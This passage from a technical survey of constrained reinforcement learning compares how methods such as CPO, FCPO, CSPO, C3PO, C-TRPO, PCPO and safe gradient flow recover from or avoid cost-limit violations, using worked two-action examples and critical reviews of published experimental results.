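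A milder version of this error still makes the policy oscillate in the two-action example, even with exact costs. If the cost gradient is too small by a factor of ten, a policy at p = 0.29 takes a full step for reward and reaches p = 0.34. The recovery step brings it back to 0.28, and the next step for reward takes it to 0.33, so about every second policy breaks the limit. The line search doesn't prevent this, because its estimate of the change in cost is too small by the same factor.

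FSRL, another open-source library, has a different mismatch. By default, it divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation, then adds the predicted change in these rescaled values to the average episode cost. The predicted change is then the same size whether a collision costs 1 or 100, but the limit still depends on that cost. FSRL's line search tries up to ten step lengths and keeps the last one if all ten fail the checks, whereas OmniSafe restores the old policy. If either library's version of CPO breaks the limit, the cause may therefore be the code and not the method.

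### CPO in the 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on the Circle task with a point-shaped robot, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. They also used a Gather task, in which a point or an ant earned a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point version had two apples and eight bombs, and the limit was 0.1 bombs per episode.

CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five combinations of robot and task. With the point robot, the average cost followed the limit almost exactly. In Ant-Circle, where the primal-dual method's cost spiked when the robot learned to run, CPO quickly settled near the limit. CPO generally kept to the limits better than the primal-dual method, and it did so without earning less reward. Since both methods used the same kind of trust-region step, this is good evidence that recalculating the multiplier helps.

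The curves average five runs for the point robot and ten for the other robots, so they are weaker evidence about individual policies. The point may have done best partly because each update had more episodes for measuring the cost. Its tasks used 50,000 time steps per update, and its Gather episodes lasted 15 steps, which gives more than 3,000 episodes. The ant's Circle task used 100,000 steps per update, but its episodes lasted 500 steps, which gives about 200 episodes. The humanoid had only about 50 full-length episodes per update.

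### The effect of cost shaping

In every task except the point's Gather task, Achiam and colleagues also gave CPO a safety margin through the extra cost for predicted danger, which they call cost shaping. They predicted danger over the next 5 steps for the point and 20 for the larger robots, using a small neural network that they retrained at each update.

A policy that keeps the combined cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it, because the extra cost is never negative. If a robot's true discounted cost is 8 and the predicted risk adds 2, CPO treats its cost as 10. The robot also incurs some extra cost as it moves towards the edge of the strip, before it crosses, so the data contain information about danger even when actual violations are rare.

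Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with and without the extra cost and compared the true costs. Without it, CPO almost, but not fully, satisfied the limit. With it, the true cost was generally lower, and they conclude that the extra cost almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

The comparison doesn't separate the two possible reasons for the improvement. Training with a lower limit would also have created a margin, but the experiment didn't test this. Cost shaping also doesn't guarantee a large enough margin. If the network predicts little danger in a state where the robot is about to leave the strip, the extra cost there is too small. The weight of the extra cost also needed adjusting, and was 1 in the Circle tasks but 0.01 in the ant's Gather task.

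## What happens when training starts outside the feasible region?

The first policy in a training run may already exceed the cost limit, for example because its network is untrained or was trained earlier without a limit. A designer may also lower the limit partway through a run. Whenever an update breaks the limit, the next update starts from an infeasible policy. The algorithm then has to reduce the cost before it can raise reward within the limit. This can take many updates and give up more reward than necessary, and in some problems the algorithm never succeeds.

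### When the limit is out of reach

If the current policy is far above the limit, no policy in CPO's trust region has a predicted cost within it.

A short calculation gives the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows. As before, b is the gradient of the cost, F is the Fisher information matrix, and s = b·F⁻¹b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted change in cost, b·Δ, can't be larger in size than √s × √(Δ·FΔ). The trust region requires ½Δ·FΔ ≤ δ, so the second factor is at most √(2δ). The limit is therefore out of reach whenever

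J_C − d > √(2δs).

In the two-action example at p = 0.6, b and F both equal 0.24, so s = 0.24. With δ = 0.01, one update can reduce a violation of 0.3 by about 0.07. Reaching the limit in a single update would require a δ about 19 times larger.

CPO's worst-case bound doesn't cover this situation, because Achiam and colleagues prove it for an update that satisfies the predicted limit.

### CPO's recovery step

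The recovery step that CPO takes in this case lowers the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows:

Δ = −√(2δ/s) × F⁻¹b.

Starting from p = 0.6, four such steps lower p to 0.53, 0.46, 0.39 and then 0.32. The limit is then close enough for an ordinary CPO update to cover the remaining 0.02.

In this example, reward has to fall with cost because the risky action produces both. In most problems, some of the lost reward is avoidable. Suppose a delivery robot drives too fast near people and also hasn't learned the shortest route. A recovery step uses the whole trust region to slow the robot down and ignores the route. It may even choose a longer route if that route passes fewer people.

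Accepting a slightly smaller cost reduction could preserve much of the reward. The trust region limits the length of the step, so a step that achieves 90% of the possible cost reduction can still move 44% of its length in directions that don't affect cost (because 0.9² + 0.44² is about 1).

### A multiplier that starts at zero

A Lagrangian method has no infeasible subproblem, since it always has a gradient to follow. But if λ starts at zero, that gradient has no cost term at first, even when the policy is far over the limit.

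With the earlier continuous-time updates, in which the policy and λ move at the same rate, the expected cost of a run that starts at p = 0.6 and λ = 0 first rises, reaching 0.83 before λ reaches 1 at about 2.2 time units. The cost returns to the limit only after about 5.5 time units. If the updates had disregarded reward and lowered the cost at the same speed from the beginning, the run would have reached the limit in 1.3 time units.

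A slower multiplier makes this much worse. If λ moves a tenth as fast, the expected cost rises to 0.9997 before it starts to fall. Yet the two-time-scale theorems require λ to move ever more slowly relative to the policy.

Starting λ above zero shortens this phase. To reduce the initial convergence time, Tessler and colleagues started it at 0.6 in a grid world where a rover had to avoid rocks. They started it at 0 in their six robot tasks. But the designer has to guess the starting value, and too high a value limits reward, as in the earlier test with λ = 1,000.

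### A cost gradient close to zero

Once the agent takes the risky action almost every time, the cost gradient is very small, so it moves the policy away from that action only slowly. In the two-action example, where p is the probability of the risky action, the gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

Suppose an algorithm starts at p = 0.999 and only lowers the cost. With ordinary gradient steps of size 1, it needs about 1,000 updates to reach p = 0.3, and the first 500 only bring p down to 0.998. The natural gradient of the cost is 1 for every p, so each step of size 1 lowers θ by 1. Going from p = 0.999 to p = 0.3 means lowering θ from 6.91 to −0.85, which takes eight updates.

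The natural gradient corrects for how the policy is parameterized, but it can't make up for missing data. At p = 0.999, nine out of ten batches of 100 episodes contain no safe action. Every episode in such a batch has the same cost, so the estimated cost gradient is zero, and rescaling it leaves it at zero. An entropy bonus can help by keeping the safe action from becoming so rare.

### Stopping above the limit

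Cost descent can also get stuck permanently at an infeasible local minimum, a policy whose cost is above the limit but rises with every small change. Suppose a robot has to cross a wall with two gaps, and the limit is 0.3. Crossing through the left gap, which is full of rubble, costs 0.5, crossing through the right gap costs 0.1, and hitting the wall costs 1. If the policy can only output a single steering direction and starts near the left gap, gradient descent settles on steering through the middle of that gap, at a cost of 0.5. To reach the right gap, the policy would first have to steer the robot into the wall, which would raise the cost.

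A Lagrangian method also stays outside the feasible region. Its multiplier λ keeps rising, but it multiplies a cost gradient of zero. Natural gradients and larger penalties fail for the same reason.

Tessler and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible. They call this the minimal requirement for a gradient method to reach a feasible policy under a general constraint. If the assumption fails, their algorithm still converges, but possibly to an infeasible policy. Their upper bound on λ then only determines how strongly the algorithm discourages cost.

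The assumption is plausible when the agent can avoid cost by doing nothing. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a limit on average motor torque. A policy that applies no torque is feasible, and if gradient descent can reach such a policy from every θ, the guarantee holds. The same reasoning applies to a speed limit, because the robot can stand still. It doesn't apply to a robot that incurs cost by standing in a danger zone, because that robot has to learn how to leave.

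The assumption also holds in finite problems that have a feasible policy, if the agent can use every randomised policy and every policy visits every state. The agent can then shift its visit frequencies slightly towards those of a lowest-cost policy. This lowers expected cost immediately, because expected cost is linear in the frequencies, so only the lowest-cost policies can be local minima. In the example with the wall, a policy that could randomise between the gaps would lower its cost by using the right gap in 1% of crossings, then 2%, and so on.

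Tessler and colleagues also assume, for the version of their algorithm that uses a critic, that every local minimum of the discounted sum of costs satisfies the actual limit. They need this assumption because this version trains the policy on the discounted sum, even if the limit applies to something else, such as average torque or the probability of a crash.

Discounting can break that connection. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 5 that arrives 20 steps later counts as 0.61, so the agent prefers it to a cost of 1 now. If the actual limit is an undiscounted total of 2, the policy with the lowest discounted cost is infeasible. Tessler and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, estimating the gradient of the actual constraint from whole episodes, which is noisier and needs more data.

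### Stuck at the boundary

A recovery step can leave the policy just inside the limit. Milosevic and colleagues report that C-TRPO, whose trust region excludes policies with a predicted cost above the limit, can get stuck there when it starts from an unsafe policy. If the expected cost is 0.299 and the limit is 0.3, the trust region excludes every policy that would raise the predicted cost by 0.001 or more, so most steps towards higher reward are too long. A single noisy measurement above 0.3 also sends the algorithm back to recovery.

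C-TRPO uses hysteresis when switching between recovery and ordinary updates. It starts recovering when the measured cost exceeds d, but returns to ordinary updates only when the cost has fallen to a lower threshold, which was 0.8d in all the paper's main experiments.

With d = 0.3, recovery continues until the cost is at most 0.24. From p = 0.6, this takes six full recovery steps and ends at p = 0.20. The agent therefore temporarily gives up about 0.1 of the reward available at the limit, but gains room for several ordinary updates.

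The lower threshold also makes false recoveries less likely. If the true expected cost is 0.31, the average over 100 episodes is 0.3 or less about 46% of the time, but 0.24 or less only about 8% of the time. But a margin proportional to d disappears when d = 0, so a designer who wants no collisions can't use this rule.

Milosevic and colleagues ran CPO and C-TRPO with and without hysteresis on eight tasks, with five runs each. Hysteresis made both methods safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. But C-TRPO without hysteresis had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so most of C-TRPO's advantage came from its trust region.

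### Recovering without giving up reward

Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization (Xuan et al., 2023) is designed to lower cost without lowering reward. At each update, it calculates how much more or less likely each sampled action should become, then trains the network to match these changes.

Let v be the list of desired relative changes in probability, A the list of reward advantages, and A_C the list of cost advantages. The predicted changes in reward and cost are proportional to v·A and v·A_C. A limit on the length of v replaces the trust region. If we ignore that a probability can't fall by more than 100%, the best v is a combination of A and A_C, so the algorithm only has to choose an angle between them. It then cuts off any change below −100% and recalculates the rest.

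When the policy is over the limit, the method chooses among three directions:

- If the step that lowers cost fastest doesn't lower reward, it takes that step.
- If that step would lower reward, but some other step reaches the limit without doing so, it takes the step that lowers cost most while leaving reward unchanged.
- If every step that reaches the limit lowers reward, it takes the one that lowers reward least.

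How much a step can lower cost without changing reward depends on the correlation between the reward and cost advantages. At a correlation of 0.5, such a step can achieve 87% of the largest possible cost reduction, but at 0.95 it can achieve only 31%. In the two-action example the correlation is 1, so no step can lower cost without lowering reward.

Xuan and colleagues used a lower threshold for ending recovery, as C-TRPO later did. They took the idea from bang-bang control, in which a controller switches between two extreme settings.

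The method met the cost limit in all five simulated tasks, with four or six runs per task. CPO earned the most reward in two of the tasks but broke the limit in four. On the Circle task with a point robot, switching off the method's recovery update raised the reward, but the cost reached 15, well over the limit.

That test removed recovery altogether, so it doesn't show whether a recovery step that preserves reward does better than one that ignores reward and uses the same threshold. Xuan and colleagues also didn't prove that the method converges.

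### An exact penalty

Another approach avoids a separate recovery mode by using an objective that gives every policy a score, feasible or not. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build their method, FCPO, on the objective

J_R − σ·max(0, J_C − d).

The penalty is zero when cost is below the limit and grows by a fixed amount σ for every unit above it. This is called an exact penalty in optimisation theory, because a large enough finite σ makes the best policy under the penalty the same as the best feasible policy. A smooth penalty lacks this property. In the two-action example, APPO's squared penalty without a multiplier would leave the policy over the limit no matter how large σ is.

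Sun and colleagues prove the equivalence for any σ at least as large as the correct multiplier. The two-action example shows that σ should be strictly larger. The correct multiplier in that example is 1, and with σ = 1 every policy with p ≥ 0.3 gets the same score. With σ = 2, the score rises by 1 per unit of p up to the limit and falls by 1 per unit beyond it, so p = 0.3 is the only best policy.

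Starting from p = 0.6 with σ = 2, an update on this objective lowers the cost immediately, because no multiplier has to grow first. In a problem with many parameters, a small natural-gradient step lowers the cost only if σ is larger than r/s, where r = g·F⁻¹b measures how much the reward and cost gradients agree. This ratio changes during training, so σ may have to be larger than the correct multiplier at the final policy. If σ is very large, the step is almost the same as CPO's recovery step, and the agent again gives up reward.

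### The gap between FCPO's theorem and its algorithm

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a large enough σ, an idealised version of FCPO never increases the violation, whatever policy it starts from. Once the policy is feasible, it stays feasible and its reward never falls.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy ever becomes feasible. In the example with the wall, a policy stuck in the left gap has a constant violation of 0.2, which is consistent with the theorem.

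Like the safe update for CPO, the idealised version penalises the largest error that the surrogates could make. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues replace this penalty with a trust region to allow longer steps, which again removes the guarantee. The only bound on the new update's violation is CPO's loose worst-case bound plus a planned excess, which is the violation that remains according to the surrogate. At p = 0.6 with δ = 0.01, the planned excess is about 0.23. Sun and colleagues add that the excess tends to zero over training, but the bound doesn't imply this.

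The practical algorithm also trains a neural network with PPO's clipping instead of solving for the best policy, and it splits each update into smaller problems using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM introduces a variable for the planned excess, then repeatedly improves the policy, recalculates the planned excess, and adjusts a multiplier λ.

Together, the last two steps add a multiple of the predicted excess cost to λ, then restrict λ to between 0 and σ. In practice, FCPO is therefore close to the augmented Lagrangian methods described earlier, with σ as a cap on the multiplier. If λ rarely reaches 5, this would explain why the results hardly changed when Sun and colleagues varied σ from 5 to 40.

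### FCPO's results

Sun and colleagues compared FCPO with four other methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. FCPO's final mean cost was within the limit in six tasks. In the other two, where a point robot and a car had to reach a series of goals, its mean costs were 29.8 and 31.4, respectively. None of the methods met the limit with the point robot. With the car, PID control and a simpler exact-penalty method met it, but they earned far less reward than FCPO.

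The final comparison is weaker evidence than the number of tasks suggests. For each task, Sun and colleagues trained the models with a single random seed and varied only the seed of the test episodes. They also made the policies deterministic for testing, which can change both reward and cost. In one task, FCPO's reward was about 47 during training and 96 in the test. In the Circle task with a car, the published figures for CPO and the simpler penalty method are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.

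These figures describe final policies, so they don't show how quickly FCPO recovers from an infeasible start.

### Scaling the correction by the cost gradient

The step needed to correct a given violation can be short or long, depending on how quickly cost changes with the parameters. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) therefore scales the correction by the size of the cost gradient.

They start from the shortest change in θ that would bring the cost to the limit if cost changed along a straight line:

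Δ = −(J_C − d) × b/‖b‖².

The length of this step is the violation divided by the length of the gradient. At p = 0.6 the violation is 0.3 and the gradient is 0.24, so the step lowers θ by 1.25 and gives p = 0.30. At p = 0.999 the straight-line approximation is so inaccurate that the formula lowers θ by 700, when the right decrease is about 7.8.

CSPO doesn't take this step directly. It adds a penalty of (α/2)·w·max(0, J_C − d)² to a Lagrangian version of PPO, where w is 1/‖b‖² plus some safeguards and α is between 0 and 1. The effective price on cost is then

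λ + α·w·max(0, J_C − d).

At p = 0.6 with λ = 0 and α = 0.3, this penalty weight is 1.56. Because the weight is above 1, the policy starts lowering its cost immediately, whereas plain multiplier ascent would raise the cost.

The correction weakens as the violation shrinks. If the multiplier λ stayed at zero, the policy would stop changing at about p = 0.51, where the penalty per unit of cost falls to 1. λ has to supply the rest of the correction, as the integral term does in PID control.

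Because the penalty is zero at every feasible policy, it doesn't change which feasible policies satisfy the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. Belouadah and colleagues also prove that a small enough update lowers any violation above a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below that threshold, the reward's effect on the update may outweigh the penalty's.

The convergence analysis assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, and that λ and w stay below fixed caps. These assumptions don't rule out infeasible local minima. At such a minimum the cost gradient is zero, so the correction gives no direction for reducing the cost, and the caps keep λ and w from growing without bound.

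### How quickly CSPO recovers

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 25. CSPO's final average cost was within the limit in all nine. They also introduced three measures of recovery:

- time to safety, the number of epochs between the start of a violation and the return to feasibility, with 20,000 time steps per epoch;
- reward preservation, the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it;
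- violation frequency, the share of epochs above the limit after the first 30% of training.

The table gives the average time to safety in epochs. APPO is the augmented method of Dai and colleagues.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PID control | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
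| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 20.7 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 8.7 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PID control in every task. Its advantage over APPO was smaller, and APPO was faster in three of the five running and swimming tasks. CSPO had fewer violations than APPO in all nine tasks, and in five of them it had the fewest of all six methods.

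The methods differed little in how well they preserved reward. CSPO's reward-preservation ratio was between 1.00 and 1.01 in seven tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's ratio was also close to 1 except in CarButton, Hopper and Swimmer, where the method lost 15% to 19% of its reward.

To test the effect of the gradient, Belouadah and colleagues compared violations with the smallest 30% of cost gradients to those with the largest 30%. CSPO took longer to recover when the gradient was large (5.3 epochs against 3.6 for the ant, and 6.2 against 2.3 for the humanoid). This fits its design, which weakens the correction in steep regions to avoid overshooting. They add that the slower recovery preserves reward, but this comparison doesn't support that claim, because the reward ratios were slightly lower in steep regions (0.99 against 1.02 for the ant).

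The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the scaling. With w fixed at 1, CSPO becomes a Lagrangian method with a quadratic penalty, which Belouadah and colleagues treat as similar to APPO. But APPO's penalty can begin before the cost reaches the limit and changes in strength during training, and either difference could have affected the results.

The violation frequency leaves out the part of training where an infeasible initial policy would matter most, so it mainly measures how well a method handles later crossings of the limit.

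CSPO still needs some tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for running and swimming and α = 0.3 for navigation. A larger α restored feasibility faster but temporarily reduced reward. They also tried setting α to the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1. This avoided having to choose α and was similarly safe, but it didn't consistently earn more reward than a well-chosen fixed value.

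The method also relies on an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to obtain when costs are rare or change abruptly. Dividing by a small, noisy gradient would magnify the noise, so CSPO caps w and averages it over updates. These safeguards also limit the correction in regions where the cost is nearly flat and the correction is most necessary.

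## Which methods keep every policy feasible, and what do they cost?

Several methods try to keep a run that starts at a feasible policy from ever leaving the feasible region, which would make recovery less important. They do this by making the policy approach the limit more and more slowly. As a result, they earn a lower reward, need more updates, or need more episodes per update. Most of their guarantees also assume that costs are known exactly or that steps are infinitely small.

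### Barriers

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), a method from 2020, adds a logarithmic barrier like the one described earlier to the objective:

J_R + μ·log(d − J_C).

In the two-action example, the slope of this objective in p is 1 − μ/(0.3 − p), which is zero at p = 0.3 − μ. The policy therefore settles there, and its reward stays μ below the reward at the limit, p = 0.3.

A smaller μ reduces this loss but requires smaller steps, because the barrier becomes steeper near the point where the policy settles. With natural-gradient steps in the two-action example, a step size above about 10μ makes the policy overshoot that point by more each time. If a step crosses the limit, the objective is undefined because it requires the logarithm of a negative number. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) points out that IPO therefore needs a feasible initial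 policy, and that it has no formal convergence guarantee.

In 2024, Ni and Kamgarpour gave a log-barrier method that, starting from a feasible policy, keeps every policy feasible with high probability. It takes shorter steps as the measured margin below the cost limit shrinks. To come within ε of the best reward, it needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a similar method that is feasible only at the end. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many samples instead of 16.

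### A barrier that recedes

In classical optimisation, interior-point methods remove the barrier's bias by solving the problem for a large μ and then lowering μ towards zero. The solutions trace a curve called the central path, which in the two-action example is p = 0.3 − μ. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) approximates this path with C3PO, a small change to PPO.

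Let m = d − J_C be the current policy's margin below the limit. Each C3PO update maximises

predicted change in reward − κ·max(0, predicted change in cost − w·m),

while PPO's clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one. The constant w is between 0 and 1, and was 0.05 in the experiments, so the penalty starts once an update would use more than 5% of the margin. As the policy gets closer to the limit, the penalty's starting point moves closer too.

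At p = 0.2, the margin is 0.1. With exact costs and κ above 1, the next policies have p = 0.205, 0.20975 and so on. The margin shrinks by 5% per update, so it takes about 45 updates to fall to 0.01. C3PO avoids the bias of an ordinary barrier because the margin can get arbitrarily close to zero, though it never reaches it. If the policy is over the limit, the algorithm uses m in place of w·m. Since m is then negative, the penalty applies until the predicted cost returns to the limit.

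Milosevic and colleagues also argue that approaching the limit late can improve the final reward. A neural network that reaches the limit early may get stuck there at a poor local optimum, while one that stays inside the limit longer has more room to improve. They sketch this argument but don't prove it. Their theorems concern a single update with exact predictions, for which a large enough κ gives the same solution as a trust region with a barrier. The theorems don't bound the new policy's true cost.

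C3PO with w = 1 is the same as an older method, Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), so comparing the two gives some idea of what the receding penalty adds. The table shows final averages over five runs on Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | C3PO reward | C3PO cost | P3O reward | P3O cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,122 | 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 3,020 | 27.0 |
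| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,492 | 4.2 |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 1,633 | 14.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | 0.2 | 40.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 14.1 |

The table only partly supports Milosevic and colleagues' conclusion that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods and keeps to the limit more strictly. Each method met the limit in six of the eight tasks, and P3O earned more reward than C3PO in three. C3PO's clearest successes are RacecarCircle and PointPush, where it earned several times as much reward within the limit. In PointGoal it earned high reward but its cost was well over the limit, and in CarButton its cost was more than twice the limit.

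C3PO also stayed well below the cost limit in some tasks, which suggests that the bias persisted to the end of training. In Humanoid, it finished with a cost of 1.2, whereas C-TRPO, the trust-region method by the same researchers, earned a reward of 5,746 at a cost of 12.2.

### Reshaping the trust region

C-TRPO puts the barrier into the measure of distance between policies and leaves the objective unchanged. TRPO and CPO measure this distance by the average KL divergence, which is a Bregman divergence. Each Bregman divergence comes from a convex function. The divergence of a new point from an old one is the height of the function at the new point above its tangent line at the old point. For the average KL divergence, the function is the negative entropy of the policy.

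Milosevic and colleagues add a second convex function, β·φ(m), which becomes infinitely steep as the margin m falls to zero. One choice is φ(m) = −log m. If the new policy has a margin of m′, the tangent at the old margin has the height −log m − (m′ − m)/m there. Subtracting this from −log m′ gives the extra distance, and the full divergence is

average KL + β·(m′/m − 1 − log(m′/m)).

The extra term is zero if the margin stays the same, and it grows without bound as m′ approaches zero. A trust region of any finite size δ therefore contains only policies whose predicted cost is below the limit.

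The extra term depends only on the ratio of the two margins. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can use at most about 13% of the margin. In the two-action example, C-TRPO moves p from 0.25 to about 0.257, whereas CPO moves it to 0.292. With many parameters, the extra term shortens only the part of a step that changes the expected cost. The policy can still take long steps parallel to the limit, so it tends to turn as it gets close to the limit. As β tends to zero, the update approaches the CPO update.

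The main experiments used φ(m) = m·log m, which steepens more slowly, so the trust region shrinks less sharply near the limit.

### What holds for infinitely small steps

If the steps of C-TRPO become infinitely small, θ follows a continuous flow:

dθ/dt = G⁻¹∇J_R, with G = F + β·φ″(m)·bbᵀ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, b is the gradient of the cost, and φ″ is the curvature of φ. The second part of G grows as the margin shrinks and slows any movement that raises the cost. Milosevic and colleagues prove two theorems about this flow for finite problems in which θ can represent every randomised policy:

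- A flow that starts inside the feasible region never leaves it.
- The expected reward converges to that of the best feasible policy.

If there are several optimal policies, the flow ends at the one closest to the starting policy under the new divergence.

In the two-action example with φ(m) = −log m, the margin m shrinks at a rate of about m²/β near the limit, so after a long time t it is about β/t. An ordinary barrier with μ = β/t would leave the same margin. The flow therefore behaves like a barrier method whose μ falls to zero over time, so it can stay feasible without a lasting loss of reward.

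### Why estimation error breaks the guarantee

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the current policy's margin from a batch of episodes, and the new policy's margin from the same kind of surrogate cost that CPO uses. An error in either estimate can take the policy over the limit, where the divergence is undefined and the algorithm has to switch to recovery steps.

Suppose an agent in the two-action example is at p = 0.29 and runs 100 episodes. The true margin is 0.01, but the standard error of the measured cost is about 0.045. CPO uses the whole measured margin, so it breaks the limit whenever it overestimates the margin, which happens about 46% of the time. C-TRPO with the logarithmic φ uses only about 13% of the measured margin, so it breaks the limit only if the measured margin is at least seven times the true margin, which happens less than 10% of the time. Slowing down near the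 limit gives some protection against noise, although the invariance theorem doesn't cover this case.

The worst-case bound for a single update also improves, but not by enough to be useful. It has the same form as CPO's, with δ reduced by the part of the trust region that the barrier term uses up. If the barrier term uses up three quarters of δ, the allowed error halves. In the earlier example of CPO's bound, the allowed error would fall from about 1,400 to about 700, which is still several times the largest possible cost.

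In the experiments with C3PO, C-TRPO's final mean cost was 34.0 in CarButton and 25.3 in PointPush, both above the limit of 25. Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO's performance depends closely on accurate estimates of the cost advantage. Raising β above 1 made the updates more cautious but began to reduce the reward, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL term. They leave the effect of finite samples to future work.

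### Projecting and switching

Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), from 2020, updates the policy in two stages. It first takes the full trust-region step for reward, ignoring the cost limit. If the resulting policy's predicted cost exceeds the limit, it then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within it.

At p = 0.25 in the two-action example, the reward step has a predicted cost of 0.311, and the projection lowers the prediction to 0.30. The true cost is 0.303 because the projection uses the same straight-line approximation as CPO. PCPO's worst-case guarantee is similarly loose.

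From an infeasible start, PCPO's projection can move the policy much farther than the trust region allows. At p = 0.6, one PCPO update lowers p to about 0.30, whereas CPO needs five updates to get that far. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one is 0.18, or 18 times δ. The straight-line prediction works well here, but in a larger problem it may be badly wrong at that distance, and PCPO's worst-case bound grows with the initial violation. According to Milosevic and colleagues, the projection makes training more stable than CPO does but limits reward more.

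Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), from 2021, takes a reward step if the measured cost is at most the limit plus a small tolerance, and a step that lowers cost otherwise. It uses no multiplier or projection. With a tolerance of zero and natural-gradient steps of 0.1, a policy that starts at p = 0.29 alternates between 0.29 and 0.311, so every second policy is over the limit.

CRPO's convergence theorem for finite problems is compatible with this. It applies to a policy drawn at random from those at which the algorithm chose a reward step, which in this run are the policies with p = 0.29. After T updates, that random policy's reward shortfall and excess cost are both at most of order 1/√T. The algorithm doesn't need a feasible starting policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the policies in between are feasible.

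### Safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues adapt an idea from control engineering, where a controller lets a system approach a danger zone only at a speed proportional to its remaining distance. In their method, the policy moves in the direction ξ that solves a small optimisation problem:

- minimise ½‖ξ − ∇J_R‖²,
- subject to ∇J_C·ξ + (ρ/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ k(d − J_C).

The first line keeps ξ as close as possible to the reward gradient. In the second, ∇J_C·ξ is the rate at which the expected cost rises, and the right-hand side is k times the margin. The term with ρ makes the condition stricter for long steps, which leaves room for errors. The update is θ ← θ + hξ, where h is the step size. This is a convex quadratic program, and for a single limit it has the solution

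ξ = (∇J_R − λ∇J_C)/(1 + ρλ).

The algorithm calculates the multiplier λ afresh at each update, as CPO does, and also shortens the step when λ is large.

For infinitely small steps in the two-action example, ∇J_C·ξ is simply dp/dt, so the condition implies

dp/dt ≤ k(0.3 − p).

If the starting policy is feasible, the margin after time t is therefore at least its starting value times exp(−kt). With k = 1 and a start at p = 0.2, the margin is at least 0.005 after three time units.

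The same inequality makes a violation shrink at least exponentially, because the right-hand side is negative when p is above 0.3. A violation of 0.3 falls to at most 0.015 after three time units. The method therefore needs no separate recovery mode, and the policy can keep increasing its reward in directions that don't conflict with the required reduction in cost.

Outside the feasible region, however, the quadratic program may have no solution. In the two-action example, a solution exists only if k times the violation is at most (p(1 − p))²/(2ρ). With k = ρ = 1, this holds only up to about p = 0.324. Reducing ρ to 0.05 makes recovery from p = 0.6 possible but leaves less room for estimation errors. When the robot is stuck in the left gap of the wall with its cost above the limit, the cost gradient is zero, so no choice of ρ helps.

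*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) develops theory that covers several limits and the reuse of old episodes. For the continuous flow, the paper proves that every bounded run that starts at a feasible policy stays feasible and converges to the set of policies that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Bounded runs that start at an infeasible policy also converge to this set if the quadratic program always has a strictly feasible solution. Some local optima also satisfy the first-order conditions, so the final reward may be well below the best possible.

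### How many episodes a safe update needs

The papers on safe gradient flow also calculate how much data keeps a single finite step safe. Let L be a bound on how quickly the cost gradient changes with θ. The step size has to satisfy kh < 1 and Lh < ρ. The next policy is then feasible if the measured cost and the measured cost gradient are both within

M = [(1 − kh)m + (h/2)(ρ − Lh)‖ξ‖²] / (1 + h‖ξ‖)

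of their true values, where m is the measured margin. The first part of M is the margin that the update leaves unused, and the second is the extra room provided by ρ.

The required number of episodes grows as 1/M². It also grows with the number of policy parameters, because the gradient has one component for each. Suppose k = ρ = 1 and h = 0.5 in the two-action example, and the designer wants the next policy to be feasible with 95% probability. The bound then requires about 3,200 episodes for one update at p = 0.2 and about 310,000 at p = 0.29. At the best feasible policy, the margin and the step are both zero, so no finite number of episodes is enough.

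Keeping every policy feasible over 1,500 updates with 95% probability takes less than three times as many episodes per update as guaranteeing feasibility for a single update. The increase is this small because the required number of episodes depends only logarithmically on the allowed failure probability.

The same bound applies to a policy slightly over the limit, as long as M is positive. For larger violations, M becomes negative, and the theorem no longer guarantees that one update will restore feasibility.

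M depends on the measured margin and step, so the algorithm can check the condition only after collecting the episodes. Mestres and colleagues propose adding episodes until the check succeeds. The stated probability doesn't account for these repeated checks, which make it more likely that a batch passes by luck.

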